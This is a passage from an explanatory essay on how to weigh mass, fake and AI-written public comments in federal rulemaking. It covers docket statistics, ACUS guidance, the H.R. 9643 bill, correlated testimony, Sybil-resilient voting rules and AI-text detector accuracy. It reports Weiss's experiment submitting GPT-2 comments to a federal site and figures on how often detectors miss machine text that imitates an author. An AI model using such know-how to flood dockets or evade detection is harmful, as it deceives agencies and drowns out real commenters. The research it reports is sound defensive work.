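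Other rules require the agency to make a value judgement. The Regulatory Review essay mentions how the Bureau of Land Management balances scenery and recreation against mining and timber, and how much a nearby accessible bathroom matters to the dignity of wheelchair users. Engineering can't settle these questions, and it's reasonable for an agency to want to know what people think, especially the people affected. A preference is also more informative when the agency knows who holds it. A wheelchair user's view of the bathroom rule should count for more than a stranger's, but only if the commenter really uses a wheelchair, so preference and testimony overlap here.

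A large number of comments can also reveal a common misunderstanding. When the US Department of Transportation considered letting owners fit switches to turn off their airbags, many people wrote in with fears about airbags that were largely unfounded. The department held focus groups rather than treating the letters as votes to let everyone switch off their airbags. It concluded that a public information campaign would correct the misconceptions and do more for safety. The number of letters was still useful because it showed that the fear was widespread. If sockpuppets had sent most of them, the department might have spent money correcting a belief that hardly anyone held.

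Even where acceptance matters, a docket count gives the minimum number of people who hold a view, not the percentage of the public who do. If 3,000 verified residents of a town of 10,000 object to a quarry, at least 30% of the town objects, whatever the other 7,000 think, and any council would want to know that. But 3,000 verified objections to a national rule come from fewer than one in 100,000 Americans, so they show that opposition exists but give almost no information about how common it is. A survey of a thousand randomly sampled people would measure that far better than a million comments.

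The number of comments deserves the most weight when the question is partly about what people will accept, the affected population is small and known, and somebody has checked that the commenters belong to it. Most federal dockets fail to meet at least the last condition.

### How large dockets have become

Large dockets used to be rare enough that agencies could treat each one as an exception. Marcum and Paine put the average at about 279,000 published comments a year from 2008 to 2015, about six times the level of the early 2000s. Volume then grew more than fivefold in the following decade. Agencies did not open enough new dockets to explain the growth, so the number of comments per docket must have risen.

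The average number of comments per docket is a poor guide to what a typical docket receives. In Marcum and Paine's data the average is about 317, but a typical docket gets far fewer. GAO's audit sampled ten proposed tax regulations at random. Nine of them received 280 comments in total, including one that received none, while the tenth, on religious exemptions from health coverage requirements, received 11,050. The mean for the ten is 1,133 and the median is 13.5.

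Such a distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values occur far more often than in a bell curve. Marcum and Paine found that comment counts roughly follow a power law, in which dockets become rarer by a constant factor with each doubling in size. Recent years don't fit a strict power law, and the lognormal, another skewed distribution, fits about as well. For someone reading a docket, it matters more that the tail has been getting heavier. Dockets with thousands of comments, once unusual, are becoming common. Dockets with more than 100,000 remain rare, but two recent proposals, the OMB grants rule and a Census Bureau plan on which residents to count, passed that number. Earlier versions of both had attracted little interest.

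These figures cover published comments on one website, and the totals are lower because some agencies post only one copy of a form letter. The website also leaves out several large regulators, including the FCC. The FCC's 2017 net neutrality docket received 22 million comments, most of them fake, which is more than all the rulemaking dockets in Marcum and Paine's data combined.

An assistant should compare the number of comments with what similar proposals usually receive before calling it large. Two hundred comments may be extraordinary for an obscure tax rule, while two thousand on a rule that national groups are fighting over could mean that their campaigns persuaded few people to comment.

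### What effort used to show

The best argument for taking comment counts seriously, and for worrying about AI, is Senator Cabaldon's point that the effort of commenting showed how much people cared.

Suppose 10,000 people live near a proposed quarry. Two hundred of them would spend an hour commenting against it, and 3,000, including those 200, would spend a minute. If commenting takes an hour, the agency gets 200 comments and can infer that every writer cares a good deal. If it takes a minute, the agency gets 3,000 comments but can't tell which 200 came from the people who care most. As commenting has become easier, the count has become a better measure of how many people object but a worse measure of how strongly they object.

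Agencies that used effort to judge how strongly people felt were relying on a flawed measure, because effort also depends on free time and schooling. A retired lawyer can spare an hour much more easily than a nurse who works night shifts and has two children, and a confident writer needs less time to write a comment. Language models make commenting easier, especially for people who were previously kept out, such as a shopkeeper who needs help with English.

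One-click form letters already took little effort to send, but they are easy to recognize. A reader who sees the same paragraph 2,500 times knows that each signer did very little, and can give less weight to how strongly the signers seem to feel while still counting each of them. A thousand differently worded letters from a language model each look like an evening's work, so the reader can't tell how little effort went into them.

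The effort of writing comments also limited fraud. At half an hour each, a thousand distinct and convincing letters would take one person 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. A language model can write them in an afternoon for a few dollars. In 2017 it was already easy to flood the FCC with millions of crude duplicates, but it was hard to make false comments that didn't resemble one another. A large number of varied, thoughtful letters therefore used to be fairly good evidence that many thoughtful people had written them, but it no longer is.

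Some signals still take effort to produce. People who attend a hearing give up part of a day, and officials can question them. At an IRS hearing that GAO's auditors watched in July 2025, two members of the public spoke by telephone, and officials asked follow-up questions to understand their concerns. Specific detail is also informative, if somebody can check it. For an organised campaign, it helps to know how many people the organiser contacted. Twenty thousand replies from 25,000 people would show much stronger feeling than the same number from half a million, as in Los Angeles. Organisers rarely publish that figure, so an assistant can suggest that the user ask for it. The assistant shouldn't infer strong feelings from the length, polish or variety of the comments.

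### What official guidance asks of agencies

The main federal guidance on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments is Recommendation 2021-1, which ACUS adopted in June 2021, before ChatGPT's release. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021), it covers tools such as reCAPTCHA and software that finds duplicates, and encourages agencies to say more directly which types of comment would help them. As GAO summarises it, agencies should consider posting one representative example of identical comments, or reporting separately how many they received, and should flag computer-generated comments. The recommendation doesn't cover how much weight agencies should give to a large number of comments.

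*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, the law review article that grew out of the ACUS study, concluded that such comments were not a crisis "at this time" and that there was no evidence of widespread harm to particular rules. The researchers based this partly on 2020 interviews with staff at four rulemaking agencies and at GSA, and said the interviews were not a representative sample. Their conclusion may still be right, but they reached it when a computer-generated comment usually meant a template with its words rearranged. ACUS had defined the term to mean that software replaced the human both in writing the comment and in contacting the agency. Under that definition, a person who asks a chatbot for a draft and then submits it herself has not sent a computer-generated comment.

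Five years later, GAO found that the IRS had no policy for mass comments or comments written with AI. The IRS's rulemaking handbook mentions neither, and officials had no threshold for deciding when comments count as "mass". They had software that finds near-duplicates, but had used it on only about five proposed rules, partly because uploading the comments could take longer than sorting them by hand. They had no way to identify comments written with AI. GAO recommended that the IRS set up procedures to identify, document and deal with mass comments, including AI-assisted ones.

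The Treasury disagreed, replying that its existing guidelines reflect extensive experience with mass comments and are deliberately non-prescriptive. This position has some merit, since the legal duty is the same at any volume, the two big dockets finished roughly on schedule, and a detailed procedure for spotting AI text could be out of date within months. GAO also doesn't identify a significant point that the IRS missed because it lacked a policy. But GAO answered convincingly that the manual contains no specific guidance on mass comments, prescriptive or otherwise. A short policy could at least require staff to record how many submissions they grouped together and on what basis, which would help outside readers even if the rule came out the same.

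ACUS returned to the subject in April 2026, when it sought consultants for a new project, described in Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026), on how agencies receive, publish, analyse and answer public comments, including with AI. It requested public comments on October 26. The deadline is December 28, according to PolicyRisk's *Feds Adopt Tips to Make Bureaucracy Slightly Less Clunky* (2026). The project's timetable points to a vote by the full ACUS membership in December 2027 or June 2028, so agencies will have no new advice from ACUS until then.

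### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill introduced by Representative Clay Higgins as H.R. 9643, would require agencies to verify, as far as possible, that a human being submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments where they can reasonably identify them. The Office of Management and Budget would issue guidance within 240 days, and each agency would then need a public policy on computer-generated and mass comments. The purpose clause states that the bill should "in no way be understood to discourage mass comments". Another clause states that nothing in the bill affects how an agency considers them, so it would not change how much weight the law gives to the number of comments.

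Its definition of a computer-generated comment is better than most. A comment meets the definition if software primarily generated its "substance", regardless of who or what worded it. The shopkeeper who told a chatbot about her own shop supplied the substance herself, so her letter probably wouldn't count as computer-generated. But a clerk would struggle to apply this test from the text alone, because a fluent letter doesn't show who thought of its contents.

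The check for a human sender is less well suited to the problem. In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Higgins explains that the bill arose partly from identical comments sent from false profiles, many of them run by one person. But a person who types in forty invented names would pass the check, because the sender is human. The bill defines a mass comment as one from "different signatories or entities", and because it doesn't require anyone to check that a name is real, forty false profiles would look like forty signatories. That omission may be deliberate, since an identity check would end anonymous comments and discourage some honest people, but it leaves malattribution largely unaddressed.

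The House Oversight Committee approved an amended version by 24 votes to 19 on July 22, 2026 (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026). The vote split entirely along party lines, with Republicans in favour, according to the tracking site Legis1, although Higgins said the amendments had addressed the minority's concerns. In August LegiScan still listed the committee vote as the latest action, so the full House had not passed the bill.

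The original bill would have let an agency post a single sample of a mass comment if it marked the sample with the number of matching submissions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), offered by committee chair James Comer, drops both the permission and the condition but keeps the label for mass comments. Some agencies already post one letter to represent thousands. Under the substitute, a reader of such a docket would learn that the letter belonged to a campaign, but the agency would not have to say how many people had sent it.

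## How much repeated comments add

Suppose 300 people tell an agency that a factory has polluted a river. If each of them saw dead fish on a different day, the agency has 300 observations, but if they all read the same newspaper article, it has only one source, which may be wrong. A reader trying to find out what happened therefore has to ask how the commenters came to believe that the factory polluted the river.

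The source matters much less to a reader who wants to know how many people oppose the factory's permit. Someone who opposes it because of a newspaper article still opposes it. Repetition adds different amounts to testimony and to preferences, so an AI needs to count them differently.

### When agreement is evidence

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the best-known argument for trusting a majority. Suppose a jury votes on whether a defendant is guilty. Each juror has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the jurors' errors are independent. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the majority becomes more likely to be right as the jury grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time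 in a jury of 11 and about 98% of the time in a jury of 101.

The theorem depends heavily on independence, and commenters who have never spoken to one another may still not be independent. For example, two strangers who read the same mistaken article will make the same mistake. The encyclopedia entry calls such influences common causes. Its examples include shared evidence, shared concepts, and conditions such as noise or heat that affect everyone's judgement.

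Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, reworked the theorem for jurors who all see the same evidence. In their model, the truth affects the votes only through that evidence. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Competent jurors will tend to draw the wrong conclusion from the hair, and a larger jury will do so more reliably.

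They also describe an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors have voted "not guilty". The observer should expect the eleventh juror to do the same, because ten wrong votes suggest that the evidence is misleading. Under Condorcet's assumptions, the first ten votes would not help the observer predict the eleventh.

As a jury of this kind grows, its chance of reaching the right verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence is misleading one time in ten, a jury of a million will be right only about 90% of the time. Extra jurors correct one another's misreadings, but not flaws in the evidence itself. Similarly, 300 readers of a newspaper article can establish what the article said, but not whether the reporter visited the right river.

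### The effective number of reports

Most sets of 300 comments contain more than one independent observation but fewer than 300. Survey statisticians have long used a formula for such cases.

Suppose m people each estimate how deep the floodwater was on their street. Their estimates are equally reliable, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho). If ρ is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if ρ is 1, everyone makes the same error. Write v for the variance of one estimate, which measures how far it tends to stray from the truth. The average of all m estimates then has a variance of v(1 + ρ(m − 1)) / m, while the average of k independent estimates has a variance of v / k. Setting these equal and solving for k gives the effective number of reports:

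m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

If 1,000 reports have a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as 10 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much as 2.

| Reports | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The effective number of reports never exceeds 1/ρ, however many arrive. At a correlation of 0.1, the first ten reports are worth about 5 independent ones, and the next 990 add less than 5. Even a correlation of 0.01, which most people would ignore, removes about nine-tenths of the value of 1,000 reports.

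The correlation in the formula is between people's errors, which is different from how much they agree. Two neighbours who each measured the water carefully will agree because both are nearly right, even if their errors are unrelated. Treating all agreement as a sign of copying would discard good evidence.

The formula also assumes that every pair of reports is equally correlated, but real comments come in groups. Suppose 1,000 people in 50 villages report flood damage, 20 from each village, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a village and none between villages. Each village's reports are worth about 1.9 independent ones, so the whole set is worth about 95. If all 1,000 people lived in one village, their reports would be worth about 2. For testimony, then, the number of separate sources is more informative than the number of comments.

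An assistant can rarely calculate an effective number for a real docket, because nobody knows ρ and most testimony isn't a measurement. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, adds that the formula gives the exact amount of information only in a simple model where errors follow a bell curve and all correlations are equal. Saying that 1,000 comments were "worth 9.9" would therefore be false precision. The assistant can fairly say that the comments seem to repeat one account, and that the thousandth repetition adds almost nothing to the earlier ones.

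### Copies that don't look like copies

Bara's paper is about AI systems that give one document to many copies of a model and treat the matching answers as confirmation. It defines an "epistemic Sybil" as a report that adds no information about the truth for someone who already has the earlier reports. In symbols, I(Θ; Z | R) = 0, where Θ is the fact in question, R is the set of earlier reports, Z is the new report, and I is the information Z provides about Θ beyond what R provides.

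An ordinary Sybil attack needs false identities, but an epistemic Sybil can be a real, honest person. A resident who sincerely repeats a leaflet's claim about flooding adds no new evidence if the agency already has the leaflet.

Still, an AI shouldn't ignore every report after the first from each source. Two people who read the same 300-page engineering study may notice different problems and together extract more from it than either did alone. But as Bara shows, no number of readers can extract more information about the dam than the study contains.

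Someone who has only the text often can't tell how many sources there were. Bara proves this with a small example. Two reports both answer "yes", each is right 70% of the time, and "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand. The probability that "yes" is right is 70% if the second report is a copy of the first, and about 84% if the two are independent. The text is the same in both cases, so any single probability the reader gives, however skilled the reader is, must be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

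The proof shows that no method based on text alone can work for every possible history of the comments. Real comments still often contain clues to their origin, such as the same misspelled street name in forty letters, and Bara accepts that similarity can be evidence of a common source.

Bara also ran experiments in which a small language model read short memos about invented companies and worked out their quarterly revenue. The figures in each memo implied a revenue somewhat different from the true one. Bara treated the model's answers as independent and combined them into a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The range did so for 94.0% of 300 companies with one answer per company, but for only 26.3% with 32 answers from the same memo. The extra answers barely improved the estimate, but the range narrowed as if they came from 32 different memos.

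When Bara kept the number of answers at 16 and spread them over more memos, the success rate rose from 40.0% with one memo to 92.7% with sixteen, so the number of answers was not a problem in itself.

Accounting for which answers shared a memo also helped a good deal, keeping the success rate on the first test between 85.0% and 94.0%. The rate still fell short of 95%, largely because the model tended to repeat its mistakes when it reread a memo. Bara estimated the correlation between these reading errors at 0.719. Together with the memo's own error, that implies an overall correlation of about 0.81, so 32 answers were worth only about 1.2 independent ones. An assistant that summarises a docket five times and takes the agreement between its summaries as confirmation would also be treating correlated readings as independent.

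Grouping similar reports and counting each group once can measure differences in wording rather than the number of sources. Bara tested this method on sets of four reports, which came from either one memo or four. The reports' written explanations were worded either similarly or differently, and a program grouped them by similarity. Changing the wording changed the average number of groups by 1.425, while raising the number of memos from one to four changed it by 0.040, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

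Making the program stricter or more lenient did not solve this. It could wrongly merge similarly worded reports from different memos, or wrongly separate differently worded reports from the same memo. At every setting, it made at least one of these errors in about 85% or more of the relevant pairs.

The test was deliberately harsh, since the explanations came from stock templates rather than from the memos and their wording held no trace of where the answers came from. Bara also tried only one small model, one kind of document and one way of grouping. Most real letters would keep some trace of their source, but a campaign that has a language model reword a letter a thousand times is removing those traces. Thirty neighbours who each saw the same flood, on the other hand, may all write "my street was under water in March". A program that removes similar comments could then count the campaign's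 letter a thousand times and the neighbours once.

A record of each comment's source would help more than any comparison of wording. But as Bara notes, people can lie about their sources, and two sources that look separate may both depend on a third that nobody recorded.

### How large a majority is safe

This discounting doesn't apply to preferences. Jury theorems are about questions with a correct answer, and a person's opposition to a permit isn't an estimate of anything. False votes do distort a count of preferences, though.

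Suppose some of the votes may be false, but nobody knows which. Let σ (sigma) be the false share of all votes, so that the real share is 1 − σ. In the worst case for the side that is ahead, every false vote is on its side. To have a majority of the real voters, it needs more than half of them, or (1 − σ)/2 of the total. Adding the false votes gives the share it must have in the full count:

σ + (1 − σ)/2 = (1 + σ)/2

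If 10% of the votes may be false, a side needs more than 55% of the total to be sure of a majority of the real votes. That threshold rises to 60% if 20% may be false, and to 70% if 40% may be. *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) proves that no lower threshold is safe, because the winning side could have all the false votes and just under half of the real ones.

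The same rule is easier to apply in whole numbers. A side can be sure of a majority among the real votes only if its lead is larger than the number of false votes. On Washington's tax bill, the opponents led by at least 90,000 sign-ins, so they had a majority among the real ones unless at least that many of their own were false. On the net neutrality docket, about 82% of the comments were false, so a side would have needed more than 91% of all comments to be sure of a majority among the real ones.

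Using the threshold requires an upper limit on σ. Shahaf and colleagues suggest drawing voters at random and checking whether each one is genuine, for example by looking at a Facebook profile. This is statistically sound if the check works, but a determined cheat can also invent a profile. Asking people directly can fail too. When the Los Angeles air agency tried it, hardly anyone replied.

### Voting rules that allow for false names

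A threshold can also serve as a decision rule. Shahaf and colleagues propose that a group keep the status quo unless a proposed change wins more than (1 + σ)/2 of all votes. False voters can then never force through a change that most real voters don't want, a property the paper calls safety.

A group that never changes anything is safe, so Shahaf and colleagues also require liveness, which means the real voters can still bring about a change if enough of them want it. If 10% of the votes are false and all go against a proposal, its supporters need just over 61% of the real voters. If one third are false, the proposal needs more than two-thirds of all votes, but the real voters cast only two-thirds. False voters can therefore block any change when they make up one third or more of the total.

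This scheme assumes that every real voter takes part, which rarely happens online. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) extends it to low turnout by adding imaginary votes for the status quo before taking a majority. Let μ (mu) be the share of the whole population, including false accounts, made up of real people who don't vote. They prove that no rule can guarantee both safety and liveness unless 3σ + 2μ is less than 1.

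Even with no false votes, the guarantee fails once half the population doesn't vote, because everyone in that half might prefer the status quo. The paper mentions a budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part.

The limit is looser if the people who vote are a random sample of the real population. It is then 3σ + μ < 1, which means that fewer than one in three of the votes cast can be false. But people who comment on a government rule are rarely a random sample of any population, so the looser limit usually doesn't apply to a docket.

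The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has studied a stricter requirement that doesn't depend on any estimate of σ. A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by voting under extra identities, however many they create. Majority rule fails this requirement because a voter on the losing side can add false votes until that side wins (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010, *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*).

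For two options, the best false-name-proof rule that treats both alike picks the option everyone votes for, or tosses a coin if the vote is split. Once each option has at least one vote, further votes have no effect, so no one gains by casting them. But this also means that an option with 100 votes against 1 has only a 50% chance of winning. With three or more options, the best such rule first picks two of them at random, then decides between those two in the same way.

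Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, tried a weaker requirement, that voters can't gain by submitting exact copies of their own vote. They also required that nobody do worse by voting than by abstaining. Together, these conditions mean that an extra copy can neither help nor hurt the person who cast it, so it must change nothing.

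A rule of this kind can respond only to which opinions are present, not to how many people hold each one, so it must give the same result for 700 votes against 300 as for 300 against 700. If the rule always names a winner, it has to favour one option from the start, and Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no rule without such favouritism meets both conditions. In effect, complete protection against false names means giving no weight to a second vote for the same option, just as a reader gives none to a second copy of an argument.

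The two lines of research reach different results because they make different tradeoffs. Shahaf and colleagues avoid the coin toss by giving the status quo an advantage and assuming somebody can put a limit on the number of false votes. Conitzer's rule needs neither, but it barely responds to what people want. The first approach is clearly more useful for a community that has a default option and can estimate how many of its accounts are false.

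A third possibility is to make extra votes cost something. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) describes a rule in which the leading side's chance of winning grows with its lead. If an extra vote costs a hundredth of what winning is worth to the voter, the rule lets each one raise the chance of winning by at most one percentage point, so it never gains the voter more than it costs. A lead of 10 votes gives a 60% chance, and a lead of 50 makes the win certain. In a large electorate, the rule almost always picks the option an honest majority would have chosen.

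The result, however, depends on extra votes being expensive compared with the prize. If a company stands to gain $1 million from a decision and a false comment costs it ten cents, each extra vote can add only one ten-millionth to the chance of winning before false comments become worthwhile. A lead of 100,000 would then raise the chance from 50% to 51%. Groups that share the cost, such as organised campaigns, are a further problem. Wagman and Conitzer designed a second rule to withstand them. They found that when an extra vote cost a tenth of the prize and the majority was no larger than two to one, this rule could go against the majority at least 40% of the time, however large the electorate.

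Partial checks on identity may be a better use of effort. *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* (Conitzer, 2007) proposes testing whether selected groups of votes came from different people and discarding some of those that didn't. The aim is to check just enough to make cheating pointless. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* (Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer, 2012) assumes that an organiser can limit false names but not eliminate them, and examines how to judge statistically whether a two-option result is correct. That is closer to an assistant's position, because an assistant can't change how the votes were collected.

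Protecting a system against fake accounts can also make it worse for honest users. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) simulated a system that ranks each account by its weakest signal of quality rather than by an average. Networks of fake identities lost rank once they grew beyond a small size, but the rankings of honest accounts also reflected the quality of their work less accurately.

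### A docket of 1,000 comments

Suppose a docket on a proposed rule contains 1,000 comments, 700 opposing the rule and 300 supporting it. Of the opposing comments, 400 are suspect because they arrived within a few hours of each other and make the same points in the same order. Nobody has yet shown that any of them is fake.

If all 1,000 comments are real, opposition among the commenters is 70%. If the whole cluster of 400 is false, there are 300 real comments on each side and opposition is 50%. If an investigator concludes that 160 of the 400 are false, removing them leaves 540 opposed and 300 in favour, so opposition is about 64%. For any number f of false comments in the cluster, the opposing share is (700 − f) / (1,000 − f).

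Without an investigation, there is no reason to prefer the middle of the range to either end. The cluster could come from a membership drive in which every signer is real, or from one person with a script. An assistant that reported 60% because it is halfway between 50% and 70% would be making up a finding.

The safe-majority rule gives the same answer as the count. If 40% of all comments may be false, a side needs more than 70% of the total to be sure of a majority. The opponents have exactly 70%, which is one comment too few. If at most 399 comments were false, they would have enough.

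This assumes that every comment outside the cluster is real, but a careful forger may leave no visible pattern, and both sides may have forgers. Suppose up to 50 of the other opposing comments and up to 50 of the supporting ones are also fake.

| Comments removed as false | Opposed | In favour | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| 160 from the cluster | 540 | 300 | 64% |
| All 400 from the cluster | 300 | 300 | 50% |
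| All 400, plus 50 other opposing comments | 250 | 300 | 45% |
| 50 supporting comments only | 700 | 250 | 74% |

The range for the opposing share has grown from 50–70% to 45–74%, and now includes a majority in favour of the rule. The upper end accounts for undetected false comments on the supporting side, since removing them raises the opposing share. A reader who examined only the suspicious-looking cluster would not consider a figure above 70%.

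A good estimate of how many comments in the cluster are false narrows the range considerably. If 160 are false and the other 240 are real, the same allowance for undetected comments gives a range of about 62% to 68%. The opponents would lose their majority only if another 240 of their comments were false and none of the other side's were. An assistant could then say with some confidence that most of the real commenters opposed the rule, though it couldn't give the exact share.

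If all 400 comments in the cluster repeat one leaflet's claim that a similar rule closed three clinics in the next county, they count as at most one report about the clinics, however many of the signers are real.

A decision rule can also give a clear result even when commenters' overall opinion is unclear. Under the rule that Shahaf and colleagues propose, 300 supporters out of 1,000 are far too few to change the status quo, so the proposal fails whether or not the cluster consists of sockpuppets. It would fail even if 300 real people wanted it and 250 did not. In that case, an assistant could correctly report that the proposal failed under the rule, but it would be wrong to describe the result as the will of the commenters.

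## How far suspect comments can be identified

In the docket of 1,000 comments, the real level of opposition stayed uncertain because nobody knew how many of the 400 suspect comments were false. An investigator could narrow the uncertainty by comparing the comments' wording, studying how the accounts behaved, examining server records, or asking the named people whether they had commented. Each method helps answer a different question, and an assistant can usually only compare the wording.

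| Evidence | What it can help to show | Would an assistant normally have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Near-identical wording | Organisation | Yes |
| AI-text detector | Machine writing | Only if it has access to one |
| Timing | Organisation, and sometimes identity | Sometimes, but often just dates |
| Account age and shared votes | Organisation and identity | Only where the site publishes them |
| IP addresses and submission channel | Organisation and identity | No |
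| Replies from the named senders | Identity | No |

### Repeated wording

Software can find near-copies even in very large dockets. A common method, MinHash, turns each comment into a short list of numbers calculated from its overlapping runs of words. Comments that share most of their phrases get mostly the same numbers, so a program can group them without comparing every pair in full. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) used MinHash on 42.3 million federal comments, then had a language model extract the claims from one representative comment in each group.

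That works well for listing arguments, but near-copies are evidence of organisation, not of how many people sent them. A lack of near-copies doesn't rule out a campaign either. Bara proved that text alone can't always reveal a common source.

Some campaigns in the 2017 net neutrality docket varied their wording by swapping phrases in and out of a template. Weiss calculates in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* that a sentence with eight slots and three options for each has 6,561 versions. Analysts could still recognise these comments afterwards because the underlying sentence stayed the same, but a language model can write a new sentence each time.

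In October 2019, Weiss tested whether a federal website would accept such comments. He used a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's proposed changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. His program submitted them over four days, and they made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments received. He then withdrew them. He also asked 108 people recruited online to distinguish some of them from other comments. Even after some training, they were right 49.63% of the time, about as often as guessing would be.

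*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) cites research in which frequent users of ChatGPT recognised machine text accurately, but points out that expert readers can't screen text on a large scale.

A comment's substance is also an unreliable sign of whether a machine wrote it. Spangher and colleagues found that language models' comments on proposed rules were, on average, less specific than people's and included fewer citations and less lived experience. But plenty of people write vague comments, and some of Weiss's machine-written comments described relevant personal experiences.

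### AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector gives a passage a score and labels it machine-written if the score passes a threshold. Many early detectors relied on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts each word. Machine text tends to be predictable, but so does writing by people with a limited English vocabulary.

In a 2023 study reprinted in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, but almost none of the American ones. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field. When Liang's team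 had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged many more of those too.

The best commercial detectors now do far better on ordinary passages. Jabarian and Imas tested three of them, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching texts from four language models. Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% of the human passages in every genre, and the other two less than 2.5%. RoBERTa, an older open-source detector, wrongly flagged 31% to 78%. These results somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold to suit the test passages.

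The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial products at their default settings. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. All three caught nearly every passage that a model had written from a simple prompt. They missed between 10% and 18% when the model imitated a particular author, and about a quarter or more when that author was a scientist. A detector's failure to flag a comment is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote it, especially if someone had a reason to disguise the text.

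A detector can label a few hundred passages without error and still make mistakes on others. If it wrongly flagged 0.6% of human text, it would still have about a 5% chance of labelling 495 independent human passages without a mistake, and it would wrongly flag about 60 of 10,000 human comments. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used an even smaller test, in which Pangram and GPTZero correctly labelled 200 human and 200 machine texts. The best evidence for a very low error rate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), where Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period.

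A detector's threshold can matter more than which detector is used. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces a comparison in which one open-source detector wrongly flagged 100% of human texts at its loosest threshold and 0.05% at its strictest. Readers therefore learn very little from a report that "a detector flagged 3,000 comments" unless it names the detector and the threshold.

### Short, edited and second-language comments

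Many comments are much shorter than the passages in these tests. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of federal dockets related to AI, set aside comments shorter than two pages. The 2,024 form comments among them had a median length of 113 words.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, explain why length makes such a difference. Their analysis covers detectors that average a score over all the tokens in a passage, a token being a word or part of a word. An average over few tokens varies more by chance, so more human passages cross the threshold by luck. Suppose a threshold wrongly flags a share α of human passages that are n₀ tokens long. If the average human score is the same at every length, the share at length n is:

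1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that gives α at the original length. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% at 200 tokens would flag about 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50.

Real detectors don't all follow this pattern. Janga and Zhan set thresholds on 200-token passages, aiming for a 5% error rate, then applied them to 10-token passages. The open-source detector Binoculars wrongly flagged 29% of the human-written passages. Another method wrongly flagged only about 1%, because its scores for human text shifted with length, but it caught very little machine text.

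Setting a separate threshold for each length kept wrong flags at about 5%, but the detectors still missed most short machine text. Binoculars, the best of the three, caught 11% of it at 10 tokens, 29% at 100 and 59% at 200. The median form comment is roughly 150 tokens long, between the last two lengths. Janga and Zhan propose that a detector should return "not enough text" when it can't catch a useful share of machine text at that length, which seems a good rule for an assistant as well.

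Commercial AI-text detectors are more accurate. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of human text in any genre and GPTZero at most 3.3%. The share of AI text they missed varied more. GPTZero missed 44% of one model's news snippets and Pangram missed 22%, but these figures appear to come from only nine snippets.

A comment can be partly written by a person and partly by a machine. The forensic linguistics review reports that detectors do poorly when the two alternate often or when a person has revised the machine's sentences. Some products have a "mixed" label. On college application essays from before ChatGPT, Pangram and GPTZero rarely gave the "AI" label, but *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram's error rate was much higher if "mixed" also counted as AI, so an assistant that treats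 both labels as AI will wrongly accuse more people.

Even human editing can change a detector's result. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used 135,389 academic documents by non-native English writers, each before and after revision by a professional editor. On documents from before ChatGPT, 13 openly available detectors had false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. Editing raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. The study didn't include commercial detectors, and it doesn't show how much machine text the detectors with low rates would have caught.

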